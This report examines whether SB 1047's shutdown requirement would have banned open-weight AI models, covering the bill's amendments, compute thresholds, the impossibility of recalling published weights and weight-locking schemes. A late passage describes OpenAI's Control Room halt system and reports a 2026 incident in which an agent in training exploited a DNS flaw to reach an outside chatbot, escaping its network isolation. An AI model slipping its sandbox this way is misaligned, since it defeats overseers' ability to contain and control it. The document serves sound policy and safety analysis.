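# Would California's SB 1047 have banned open-weight AI models through its shutdown requirement?

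## The bill, open-weight models and the shutdown requirement

SB 1047, formally the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill on the safety of the largest AI models. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, wrote it. Both houses of the state legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The bill would have required developers of such models to be able to shut them down. Critics read this as a ban on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, because a developer cannot switch off a copy on somebody else's computer. Supporters replied that the requirement applied only to copies the developer controlled.

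### Model weights and hosted access

A trained AI model is a set of files full of numbers. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), in the final text passed by both houses, defines a model weight as a number that training adjusts and that helps determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. The files are large but otherwise ordinary. According to Techzine's *xAI makes Grok 2.5 open source*, the Grok 2.5 model published by Elon Musk's company xAI came to 42 files and about 500 gigabytes, and a full installation needed eight graphics processors with at least 40 gigabytes of memory each.

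A developer can give the public access to a model in two ways. One is hosted access, in which the model's files stay on servers that the developer runs or rents. Users send requests over the internet, through an app or a programming interface, and receive only the outputs. The developer can monitor requests, refuse some of them, and quickly change the model or withdraw it. If the developer turns off the servers, the model stops for everyone.

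In an open-weight release, the developer puts the model's files online. The download page for *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, includes commands that load the weights and start a server on the user's own machine. The page's sample requests go to that server, and Moonshot has no part in answering them. People who have the files can also fine-tune the model, which means changing its weights by training it further on new data.

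Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K3, went from hosted-only to open-weight within days. Krywko (2026) reported in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot unveiled K3 as a hosted service in mid-July 2026 and soon had to stop taking new subscribers because it lacked computing capacity. The company planned to publish the weights later that month so that other organisations could host and modify the model. Until then, Moonshot could have ended all use of K3 by closing its service, but after publication others could keep running their own copies.

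Much of the 2024 writing on SB 1047 uses "open source" where "open-weight" would be accurate. The standard definition of open source AI also requires information about training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reviewed sixteen notable open releases and found that none met this requirement. The difference hardly matters for the shutdown dispute, since a copy of the weights is enough to keep a model running.

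### What the bill was for

Senator Scott Wiener presented the bill as a set of safety standards for "the largest and most powerful AI systems". He was concerned about attacks on critical infrastructure, novel biological weapons and cyberattacks, according to his office's *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California sponsored the bill, which in California means that they championed it from outside the legislature.

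The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm". This meant mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from certain cyberattacks or from a model acting with little human oversight; and other harms of comparable severity. Before training a large model, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, write a safety plan and be able to shut it down. Before releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable critical harm.

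SB 1047 dealt mainly with how companies develop AI systems, as Kohler (2024) pointed out in *All Eyes on Sacramento*. Most state AI laws of the time dealt instead with what those systems produce, such as misinformation or discriminatory decisions. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic, which the bill would also have regulated, gave it measured support after suggesting amendments.

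Wiener's original proposal included an advisory council to support safe open-source AI, and the final text reserved one of nine seats on a new oversight board for a member of the open-source community. These provisions suggest that the legislature did not intend to outlaw open models, but they are weak evidence about what the shutdown clause would have done, because a clause can have unintended effects.

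### Which models it covered

The duties applied to a "covered model". In the main case, this was a model whose training both used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud-computing prices. The definition applied whether or not the developer published the weights.

Fine-tuning an existing covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, also created a new covered model, and whoever did the fine-tuning became its "developer". Fine-tuning below that level produced a "covered model derivative", a category that also included unmodified copies and copies combined with other software.

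Starting in 2027, a state agency could have changed the computing thresholds, but the $100 million condition would have changed only with inflation. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in its analysis for a June hearing, *SB 1047* (2024), that if the price of computing fell far enough, a model could use more than 10^26 operations, cost less than $100 million and fall outside the bill until the legislature acted.

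The committee described the bill's targets as models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". A rough calculation bears this out for open-weight models. Researchers commonly estimate the training compute of a language model with the formula

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

where a token is a word or a piece of a word. The six comes from the work that each parameter does for each token. Producing a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to correct the weights afterwards takes about four more.

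Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta published in July 2024, was the leading American open-weight model of the time. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations

Llama 3.1 405B used 38 per cent of the threshold of 10^26 operations. To reach the threshold, Meta would have had to train the same model on about 41 trillion tokens. SB 1047 would therefore not have covered the model, whatever its training cost. But the Assembly committee had estimated in June that the most advanced models used roughly a tenth of the threshold, and within weeks Meta had published one that used well over a third. A successor trained with three times the compute would have exceeded the threshold, so developers of open models had a practical reason to care what the shutdown clause required.

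The fine-tuning threshold was 3 × 10^25 operations, about four-fifths of the computing Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. A university group or start-up adapting a published model to its own needs would have used far less.

### Whether open-weight models have since crossed the line

xAI's Grok 3, a hosted model from February 2025, was the first model above 10^26 training operations in the dataset of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends. Projecting from the trend, the group expected around 30 notable models above that level by the start of 2027.

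Open-weight models took a different course. The table sets the calculation for Llama beside estimates from Epoch AI for other models.

| Model | Release | Access | Training operations | Share of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Hosted | 2.1 × 10^25 | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | Open weights | 3.8 × 10^25 | 38% |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Hosted | 5.0 × 10^26 (speculative) | 500% |
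| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | Open weights | 4.9 × 10^24 | 5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | Open weights | 4.2 × 10^24 | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | Open weights | 5.8 × 10^24 | 6% |

The later open models were more capable than Llama 3.1 405B and took far less computing to train. They needed less partly because a "mixture of experts" model uses only a fraction of its parameters on any given token, and only those parameters count in the formula for training computation. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by about four months on its index of capability. A threshold in training operations would therefore have missed several open models close to the frontier.

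For the largest recent releases, the answer is less certain. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, with 104 billion active at a time, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). Using the active parameters in the formula, Moonshot would have needed about 160 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 operations, about ten times what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. K3 therefore probably stayed below that level, but its total can't be calculated without the actual token count. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3, and the amount of extra computing is also unknown.

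Releasing Grok 3's weights would put an open-weight model above the 10^26 threshold, by Epoch AI's estimate. Jiang's *Elon Musk's xAI joins open-source AI race against China* reported that xAI promised in August 2025 to open the model within six months. TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026) reported that Musk repeated the pledge the following February. These are only pledges, however, and whether any open-weight model has crossed that threshold remains unsettled.

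### The shutdown duty and the bill's calendar

The dispute centred on the bill's requirement that, before starting to train a covered model, a developer be able to shut it down promptly. The bill's term for this was "full shutdown", which legislators redefined several times between April and August 2024. Critics and the press called the requirement a "kill switch", a phrase that does not appear in the bill.

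The nickname "kill switch" conflates a company's ability to stop a model on machines the company runs with a device inside the model's files that would let the company disable every copy remotely. The bill's final text required developers to be able to shut a model down, but it did not prescribe a mechanism. The developer had to describe in its safety plan the conditions under which it would carry out a shutdown. When carrying one out, it also had to consider whether stopping the model might disrupt critical infrastructure.

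Because the wording changed, the date of a criticism often decides whether it fits the text. The main dates, from FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, are these:

- **7 February 2024:** Wiener introduces the bill.
- **20 March to 16 May:** five amended versions appear in the Senate.
- **21 May:** the Senate passes the bill by 32 votes to 1.
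- **5 June to 22 August:** five more amended versions appear in the Assembly, making ten in all.
- **28 August:** the Assembly passes the bill by 48 votes to 16.
- **29 August:** the Senate accepts the Assembly's changes by 30 votes to 9.
- **29 September:** Newsom vetoes the bill.

### The disputed claim

The claim is that SB 1047 would have implicitly banned publishing the weights of any model above the bill's thresholds, because the developer would have had to be able to shut down every copy, and nobody can shut down copies that others have downloaded.

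Critics are right that developers cannot shut down other people's copies of open-weight models as they publish them today. Anyone with the files and suitable hardware can run the model without contacting the company that trained it. The two sides disagree about whether the bill's shutdown requirement covered those copies. Even if the critics were right that it did, the ban would have been narrower than the phrase "a ban on open-source AI" suggests, because Llama 3.1 405B and the smaller models that most start-ups and academic groups relied on fell below the threshold.

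The claim depends first on whether the shutdown clause, in some or all of its versions, covered copies outside the developer's control. If it did not, open models might still have been at risk from the court orders the bill provided for, or from the separate shutdown duty it gave operators of large computing clusters. The shutdown clause may also never have been the main obstacle, because a developer's responsibility for what others did with a published model could have discouraged open release just as effectively.

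## The case that the requirement would ban open-weight models

The argument joins a reading of the law to a fact about computer files. In its strongest form it has five steps:

1. Before a developer starts to train a covered model, it must be able to carry out a full shutdown promptly.
2. A full shutdown means stopping the model wherever it runs, including copies and modified versions on other people's computers.
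3. The developer must keep this ability after it releases the model.
4. Once the developer has published the weights, it cannot stop the copies that other people have downloaded.
5. A developer that plans to publish therefore knows in advance that it will lose an ability the law requires it to keep, so it cannot lawfully begin training.

Whether a full shutdown had to include copies on other people's computers depends on the version of the bill. The argument also requires that the duty continued after release, which critics seldom spelled out. Any developer could meet a duty that applied only before training, because no copies of the model would exist yet and the developer could stop its own training run.

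The spring and early summer versions of the bill gave critics fair grounds to assume that the shutdown duty would last. In a letter that the Software and Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024) signed and published in May, ten business groups pointed out that a developer had to keep the shutdown capability until it qualified for a "limited duty exemption". The June text printed by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also required developers to re-evaluate their protections and capabilities, within reason, so that neither the model nor its users could bypass them, but people who have a model's weights can bypass nearly anything its developer has added.

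Until June, developers could also avoid the shutdown requirement through the limited duty exemption. A developer qualified if it could give reasonable assurance that its model had no "hazardous capability" and would not come close to having one. It could then publish the model's weights without breaching the requirement. Critics answered that nobody could obtain the exemption in time. The California Chamber of Commerce, in a passage that the Assembly committee quoted, called the rule a "perpetual catch-22" because a developer had to judge the model before training it but could only judge it by training and testing it. Developers of open models faced a further difficulty because the definition of hazardous capability included dangerous abilities that appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model. The committee agreed that it was confusing to assess a model that did not yet exist.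 Its amendments abolished the exemption and narrowed the definition of full shutdown.

### Who made the argument

The California Chamber of Commerce, the state's main business lobby, made an early version of this argument on 5 April 2024. It objected that developers "must build full shutdown capabilities into their models" and might be liable for uses they could not control, "impeding their ability to open-source their models" (CalChamber 2024). The ten business groups repeated the sentence in May. "Impeding" is much weaker than "banning", and CalChamber attributed the effect to both the shutdown requirement and liability.

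Y Combinator, a start-up incubator, went further in an open letter in June. GZERO Media (2024) reported its objection that a required kill switch would be a "de facto ban on open-source AI development". ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation* reported that more than 140 technology companies signed the letter, but gave a slightly softer version of the claim, that a kill switch could act as such a ban.

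The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in open-source AI developers, had also published a letter warning that the bill would "stifle open-source AI development" (Fortune, 2024). On 2 August, it sent Senator Wiener a longer legal critique (Andreessen Horowitz, 2024), which argued that the shutdown requirement applied to every covered model "whether in the control of the developer or not". That reading depends on the unqualified words "a covered model" in the definition, and it provided the legal premise that Y Combinator's claim needed. But the firm did not conclude that the shutdown requirement would ban open release. Its separate complaint about open-source models was about an advisory committee, whose guidelines it feared could only add burdens.

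Ben Brooks, head of public policy at Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, wrote that no developer could rescind files held by millions. He noted in *California's AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech* (Brooks, 2024) that people had downloaded Meta's Llama 3 more than eight million times in the previous month. Steven Tiell of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told GZERO Media that the bill seemed to assume that the makers of a base model could control models derived from it.

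Many other opponents expected the bill to end open releases, but far fewer expected the shutdown clause to be the cause. The International Center for Law & Economics and other policy groups warned in June of a "gradual legislated phasing out of open-source AI near today's frontier". They blamed the bill's precautionary approach and its liability rules, and accepted that it would not ban any existing open model. In a letter published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), Representative Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, also expected liability to end open releases. She objected to kill switches because she thought they would scare off firms building on a model. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce told Governor Newsom that developers of open-source models might find the requirements impossible to meet because such models keep changing. In late August, CalChamber's *Floor Alert* (2024)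 based its warning about "foreclosing" open-source releases on liability, and tied its kill switch complaint to the duties of data centres.

### Why nobody can recall published weights

A weights file is data, so running the model takes a separate program. That program loads the weights into memory, converts the user's text into numbers, and calculates the next word or piece of a word by multiplying and adding. The user chooses the program, and several good ones are free. The calculation needs nothing from the company that trained the model, so a machine with no internet connection produces the same output. If the developer sent an order to stop, the user's machine would have no program to receive it.

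The maker of a phone app can have it check with a server before it starts, but a developer who publishes only a model's weights supplies no program that could contain this check.

A developer's control over a hosted model does not extend to downloaded copies, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out. Anyone with a copy can fine-tune it, merge it with other models, remove its safety training, compress it for cheaper hardware and pass it on without the developer knowing. The developer can publish a corrected version, but users do not have to install it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), there is "no way to implement a wholesale rollback of all existing copies".

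In April 2024, Microsoft researchers released a language model called WizardLM 2 and deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. By then, several people had downloaded the files and re-uploaded them to the hosting sites GitHub and Hugging Face. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* concluded that the model "effectively can never be removed from the internet". One copy, dated 16 April 2024 in Hugging Face's file history, was still available in July 2026. Hugging Face's *WizardLM-2-8x22B* page then showed 9,808 downloads in the previous month. The page lists the model under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows anyone to redistribute it.

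Meta had stronger legal rights over LLaMA, its first large language model under that name, but they did little to stop it spreading. On 24 February 2023, Meta offered the weights to researchers who applied for access and accepted a non-commercial licence. A week later, someone posted a link on the forum 4chan to a torrent, a download that users' computers pass directly to one another, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. Copies soon appeared on GitHub and Hugging Face. Meta sent takedown requests citing its copyright, and one GitHub copy went offline, according to Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*. But 4chan users said they were already running the model on their own machines, where a takedown request could not delete it. Fortune (2023) reported that anyone could now download the model, tamper with it and deploy it however they wished.

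Neither model came near SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations. Meta trained the largest LLaMA, with 65 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, which by the usual formula took about 5.5 × 10^23 operations, or roughly half of one per cent of the threshold. A covered model would probably need much more expensive hardware, so fewer people could run it at home. But the technical premise is still sound, because keeping a copy would be easy. Even Grok 2.5, at 500 gigabytes, fits on an ordinary hard drive.

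### Whether a published model could carry a switch

A developer might try to meet the requirement by building a shutdown switch into the model it publishes. The simplest design is a licence check, in which a program wrapped around the model requests permission from a server whenever it starts. To shut the model down, the developer sets the server to deny those requests. This works only if users can't read the weights, because anyone who can read them can load them into another program without the check. A working switch therefore has to hide the weights from the people who run the model, and researchers have proposed several ways to hide or partly lock them.

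*Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* (2025) describes two cryptographic techniques that can run a model without exposing its weights. In multi-party computation, two or more parties each carry out part of the calculation without seeing the others' data. If the developer is one of them, it can stop the model by dropping out. In homomorphic encryption, the computer calculates with encrypted numbers, and a developer that kept the key could refuse to decrypt the result. Researchers designed both methods to protect privacy. Using either as a shutdown switch would require the developer, or someone acting for it, to take part in producing every answer. That would be close to hosted access, even if the computers were located elsewhere.

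The same paper also describes hiding the weights in hardware. A locked circuit holds a neural network and works only in a particular configuration, so nobody can simply copy out the weights. A developer could in principle extend this to a chip that needed fresh authorisation every month. Users would then have to buy approved chips, and the developer would have to protect the weights on every machine it did not own for as long as it wanted the shutdown switch to work.

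Weaker schemes give users more freedom and the developer less control. One called TaylorMLP, which the 2025 paper also describes, replaces some of a model's weights with other numbers that produce the same outputs more slowly. The developer can choose how much slower, but the user keeps a working model that nobody can turn off.

*Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) introduced "tiered" language models, in which a secret key rearranges a small part of the weights to unlock abilities that are absent from the public version. The researchers tested this on three kinds of ability, including following instructions and recalling invented facts. Neither further training on related data nor knowing up to 90 per cent of the key recovered the locked abilities. However, the larger test model had only 650 million parameters, about one six-hundredth the size of Llama 3.1 405B. The method also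 restricts what strangers can do with a model without giving the developer a way to shut it down, since anyone can keep using the public version indefinitely and the developer has no obvious way to take back a key it has given out.

Digital watermarks offer even less, because they can identify a copy but not stop it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes them as letting an investigator recognise a copy even after someone has modified it.

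Research since the veto has not overturned the critics' premise. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) calls safeguards built for open-weight release "early-stage and technically demanding". *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) favours "encrypted execution", which would let people run a model on their own machines but make it hard for them to alter. But it says the only widely deployed way to keep that kind of control is to withhold the weights. In November 2026 the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* still treated open release as irrevocable.

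A breakthrough in locking models would not preserve open release either. The bill text in the Assembly committee's June analysis defined an open-source model as one that is freely available and "may be freely modified and redistributed". A model that needs its maker's permission to start, or that hides its weights inside an approved chip, does not meet that definition. Its users could not freely fine-tune it for a neglected language, inspect its weights or count on it still working next year. A company might have good reasons to sell such a model, and customers might prefer it to hosted access because their data would stay on their premises. But if SB 1047 had allowed developers to publish only locked models, the critics would have been right in substance.

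Limiting who receives the weights would not solve the problem, for the same reason, and such limits can also fail quickly. Meta gave LLaMA's weights only to approved researchers, and they leaked a week later.

### Whether every developer would have needed a switch

Andreessen Horowitz argued that the requirement would affect far more than covered models. The duty applied before a developer "initially trains a covered model". The firm said it was "impractical to know" before training whether a model would be covered, so every developer would have to install a kill switch to be safe.

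This is a weak argument. Coverage depended on the amount of computing used in training and on its cost at market prices when training began, as the developer reasonably assessed it. Developers plan both numbers, because they have to reserve the machines. Take a start-up that intends to train a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations

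That is about 6 per cent of the threshold, and a start-up would know if it were spending $100 million on computing. As evidence that start-ups would be covered, the firm pointed out that several had raised well over $100 million from investors to pay for training. But the threshold applied to the cost of training each model, not to the total a company had raised.

The worry makes more sense for a developer already close to the threshold of 10^26 operations. A company that planned a training run of 9 × 10^25 operations and found the model still improving might want to continue past 10^26. It would have to prepare for a shutdown in advance or stop before reaching the threshold. Only a few companies train on that scale, and they could afford to prepare.

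The objection would have applied better to the spring version of the bill, which also covered models trained with enough computing power that one could reasonably expect them to match the performance of a 10^26-operation model from 2024. SIIA and its allies complained in May that nobody could tell what this meant in practice. They had a point, since a developer would have had to forecast benchmark results before training. By the time Andreessen Horowitz wrote in August, the legislature had replaced that test with the $100 million condition.

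### Whether a switch would be a security hole

The firm also argued that kill switches are themselves dangerous. Bad actors could exploit them "as easily as regulators", it wrote, much as they could exploit an encryption backdoor, a hidden way of reading protected messages. It said developers would have to choose between making their models vulnerable and paying large penalties, and would probably leave California instead.

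This is a serious objection to a switch inside the published model. If ten thousand companies ran a model that checks in with its developer's server, a thief with the developer's credentials or a fault in the server could stop the model at all of them at once. The comparison with encryption is inexact, because a backdoor exposes secrets while a stolen shutdown key interrupts a service, but an interruption can do great harm if hospitals or power companies depend on the service. The reference to regulators is misleading, however, because under the bill the developer would have held the switch, and the attorney general would have had to ask a court for an order.

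The Assembly committee had answered the security objection more than six weeks before the firm sent its letter. The committee explained that its amendments let developers build the shutdown capability into the "hardware used to train or run a model, rather than the model itself". A company that runs a model in a data centre can already cut the power, disconnect the servers or end the process, none of which requires secret code in the weights. An intruder with enough access to do these things could stop the model with or without SB 1047. The committee told the open-source community that the models they downloaded "will not contain an immutable kill switch".

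The committee's hardware answer rebuts the encryption comparison, but not the argument that the bill banned open release. A switch in the developer's data centre stops only the developer's own copies. If the law required the developer to stop copies elsewhere, the developer would need some control over other people's hardware, which would again mean locked chips. The hardware answer therefore protects open models only in combination with the committee's other amendment, which excluded derivatives outside the developer's control.

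### A prohibition and a condition nobody can meet

No clause of SB 1047 made publishing weights an offence. Brooks conceded this, writing that "no language in the bill expressly prohibits open technology". He objected that the bill demanded the impossible from open-source developers, and that lawmakers who restrict something indirectly escape the scrutiny they would face if they did so directly. Y Combinator also meant an indirect restriction when it used the term "de facto".

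A law can ban something by allowing it only on a condition that can't be met. A city that let people keep dogs only if the dogs never barked would in effect ban dogs. On the critics' reading, SB 1047 would have treated open-weight models similarly, because a developer who trained a covered model could have met the shutdown duty only by keeping the weights private. California's Civil Code includes the maxim that the law never requires impossibilities, but it might not have helped a developer who published the weights. A court could have replied that the developer had a lawful option and chose to publish instead.

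A law that explicitly forbids publishing weights above a certain size applies whatever engineers invent and however courts read its other clauses, but a shutdown duty bans open weights only as long as it covers copies that the developer cannot stop. If legislators limit the duty to the developer's own machines, developers can easily comply and the ban disappears, even though the law still requires a "full shutdown".

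Representative Ted Lieu's later federal bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), shows how drafters can avoid this problem. It would require a company to be able to stop a model and cut off its users only if the company operates the model or a system containing it, offers it to others through a hosted service or similar interface, and earns at least $500 million a year from it. A company that only published weights would apparently fall outside this definition, although the bill lets the Department of Homeland Security revise the definition after considering how developers make their weights available. SB 1047 imposed its duty on whoever trained the model, so whether it would have banned open-weight models depended on which copies that developer had to be able to stop.

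## The case that it applied only to copies the developer controls

Senator Wiener and the bill's other defenders argued that a developer had to be able to shut down only the copies it controlled, meaning those it ran on machines it owned or rented. They rejected the second step of the critics' argument, that a full shutdown had to reach copies on other people's computers.

Suppose Meta had trained a successor to Llama 3.1 405B large enough to be a covered model, built it into a chatbot and published the weights. On the defenders' reading, Meta would have had to be able to halt the training run, switch off the chatbot and stop the copies its researchers were using. If a university had downloaded the model and kept running it during a full shutdown, Meta would still have been in compliance. Publishing the weights would not have affected Meta's ability to shut down the copies it controlled,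 so Meta could lawfully have begun training a model it planned to publish.

Under this reading, a developer could comply even if the critics were right that the duty continued after release, because it can always turn off its own computers. The reading doesn't give open models special treatment, since it also exempts stolen copies, which are equally beyond the developer's control. That is why the bill separately required protection against theft.

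The June definitions supported the defenders' reading. The text printed by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection extended full shutdown only to derivatives "controlled by a developer". This limit also covered unmodified copies, because they counted as derivatives.

### Statements from February to August 2024

Soon after Wiener introduced the bill in February, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, went through it clause by clause in *On the Proposed California SB 1047*. He concluded that a full shutdown covered only models in the developer's possession and control, and he considered this a defect and wished the duty went further. Mowshowitz broadly supported the bill, but he had no reason to invent a limit he disliked. He also wrote before business groups began to object to the shutdown clause, so his reading is better evidence than anything the bill's defenders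 wrote once the dispute had started.

On 20 May, the day before the Senate vote, Wiener wrote in *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (2024) that developers had to be able to disable a model while it remained in their possession, but not after they had open-sourced it. He said he and his staff had deliberately drafted the provision so that open-source developers could comply, and he called it "more friendly to open source developers than closed source developers".

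Wiener's statement that the requirement "no longer applies" after open-sourcing was imprecise, because a developer that publishes a model still has the files. Taken literally, it would have let Meta publish its weights and then lose the ability to switch off its own chatbot. The requirement makes more sense if it ends for the copies that others hold and continues for those the developer runs.

The open letter mentioned possible changes to the definitions of covered models and derivative models, but treated the shutdown limit as already settled. At a town hall shortly before the June amendments, Wiener repeated that the provision applied only to models in the developer's possession and said an amendment would clarify this, according to Transformer's *Wiener*. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* also reported that he had promised changes to address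 open-source developers' concerns, including those about full shutdown. His willingness to amend the clause suggests that he did not want it to reach released copies, but also that the critics had found a real ambiguity, since the spring text referred to computers in the possession of "a person" without specifying the developer.

The Assembly privacy committee adopted the control-based reading in its analysis for the 18 June hearing. It wrote that developers needed shutdown capabilities only for "rogue models they themselves control" and that downloaded models would contain no "immutable kill switch". The committee's analysis carries more legal weight than Wiener's letters. California courts start with the words of a statute. If those are unclear, judges often consult committee analyses to learn what the legislature as a whole understood, but they generally give little weight to a bill author's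 account of his own intentions.

On 1 July, Wiener wrote to Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024). He called the phrase "kill switch" "evocative but misleading" and denied that the bill would effectively ban open-source releases. He wrote that limiting the shutdown duty to models under the developer's control "was always my intent" and that he believed no version had required more. He added that the recent amendment had made this "crystal clear".

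That last claim was too strong, because the June definition still contained the unqualified words "a covered model", and Andreessen Horowitz based its August reply on them. Wiener also answered only part of Y Combinator's complaint. As he quoted it, Y Combinator had warned that the kill switch and the safety evaluations together could act as a de facto ban. In reply, he defended the shutdown provision and listed the bill's support for open source, but did not explain why the evaluations would leave developers free to publish.

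Wiener held the same position in August. He told the legal scholar Kevin Frazier in a 5 August interview that a developer had no shutdown responsibility for an open-sourced model that others were using (Frazier, Wiener and Patja, *State Senator Scott Wiener on His Controversial AI Bill, SB 1047*, 2024). On 11 August, he told Representative Lofgren that her letter had described the provision inaccurately (*Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, 2024).

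The bill's supporters gave the most precise explanation that month, in the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*. They wrote that if a developer has released a model's weights, "copies of that model used by other people are not controlled by the developer". On their reading, the shutdown requirement did not cover those copies, but the summary did not suggest that publishing the weights would end the developer's duty over the copies it kept.

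### What a developer would have had to be able to do

A developer would first have needed a way to stop training. Large training runs use thousands of processors working in step, and developers regularly save the weights as a "checkpoint" so that a hardware fault does not destroy weeks of work. The developer can also restart from the latest checkpoint after a deliberate stop.

The cost of stopping depends mostly on how long the stop lasts. Take a run that costs $100 million and lasts 90 days:

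$100 million ÷ (90 × 24 hours) ≈ $46,000 an hour

If the developer saves a checkpoint every hour, stopping training abruptly wastes at most about $46,000 of computing. Leaving the machines idle afterwards costs about $1.1 million a day, unless the developer can use them for something else. A developer might therefore hesitate to use a shutdown switch, but building one would not be very difficult.

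The developer would also have had to be able to stop serving the model to the public, which for hosted access means refusing new requests and ending the processes that run the model. The early June wording expressly included computers provided remotely by agreement, so a developer could not have avoided the duty by renting servers. It is less clear whether the developer controls a copy that a business customer runs in its own data centre under a negotiated contract. That might depend on whether the contract lets the developer order the customer to stop.

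Internal copies may be the hardest to track. Researchers run a model to test it, to generate training data and to help with their own work, often through programs they wrote themselves. A company that can close its public app in a minute may not know everywhere its staff are running the model.

OpenAI has since built a central system to deal with this. According to its *Control Room*, the system is connected to every research job that runs a model, including jobs that generate material for training and evaluation. It can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to halt it. The system is one of the safety measures in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026.

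日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news article on that document, explains that the halt acts on the shared infrastructure that runs the models, so researchers don't each have to write a stop function. The infrastructure checks whether a job has permission to run the model and briefly stores the answer, so a halt can take up to 35 seconds. If Control Room itself fails, the frontier models in research jobs stop producing output. Some of these jobs are very large, such as one in which OpenAI put 10,000 AI agents to work on a single mathematical problem.

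The design resembles a licence check attached to a published model, except that users cannot bypass it because OpenAI runs the machines. Control Room is therefore good evidence only that a developer can stop its own copies. A system from 2026 does not prove that every company could have built one in 2024, but SB 1047 required less, since it called for a prompt shutdown without setting a limit in seconds.

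Stopping quickly also depends on someone deciding to stop. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training exploited a flaw in the settings of DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses, and sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reported that monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but it took about another two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it looked for the cause.

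SB 1047 addressed this part of the problem by requiring developers to write down the conditions for a shutdown in advance, though it let them choose the conditions. The June text's list of reportable safety incidents includes some plausible ones, such as a model acting without a user's request or a critical failure of the controls that prevent people from modifying it. A developer could have named the employees who could order a shutdown and specified how long they could investigate first. This planning might have shortened the delay at OpenAI, where the warning came quickly.

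### The objection that released copies escape

Under the control-based reading, developers could still release open-weight models, but the shutdown requirement would be much less useful. If a published model turned out to help people build biological weapons, its developer could shut down its own service, but everyone else with a copy could keep using it. Mowshowitz complained about this in February: "So when we really need a full shutdown, this definition won't work." He argued that a shutdown should happen everywhere, whether or not the developer controls the machines.

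In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, written after the early June amendments, Mowshowitz agreed with Wiener that the bill had never required developers to shut down other people's copies, and he called any remaining claim to the contrary nonsense. But he saw this limit as an exception for open models that undermined the bill's safety purpose. The amendments also limited the duty to report safety incidents to copies the developer controlled, so a developer would not have had to tell the state what happened to its model after other people copied it.

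The gap also affected closed models. The committee had spoken of "rogue models" that developers control, but a developer would no longer control a model that had copied itself to outside servers or that a foreign government had stolen. The shutdown duty would have helped with a dangerous model only while the developer could still reach every copy, which is a real benefit during training and testing but a limited one afterwards.

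The exemption could have rewarded release in a narrow sense. A company that offered a model only through its own service would have had to be able to stop every copy in use, while one that published the weights would have had no duty to stop most of them. Wiener conceded this when he remarked that the provision was friendlier to open-source developers. But a company seems unlikely to publish a model for this reason, since it would give away something that cost more than $100 million to train and still need a shutdown system for its own copies. The more serious worry is that the law would have required an off switch for the models that are easiest to withdraw, but not for those that nobody can recall.

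The defenders replied that the bill dealt with released copies through other provisions, not the shutdown duty. It required a risk assessment before release, for open and closed models alike, and banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The supporters' summary noted that the tests also had to account for people modifying the model to make it more dangerous. In August, the legislature moved the duty to detail specific tests from before training to before deployment. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written by Calvin on behalf of one of the bill's sponsors, explained that developers could not always specify their tests in advance. For an open-weight model, this change put the detailed testing just before the developer lost the power to withdraw it.

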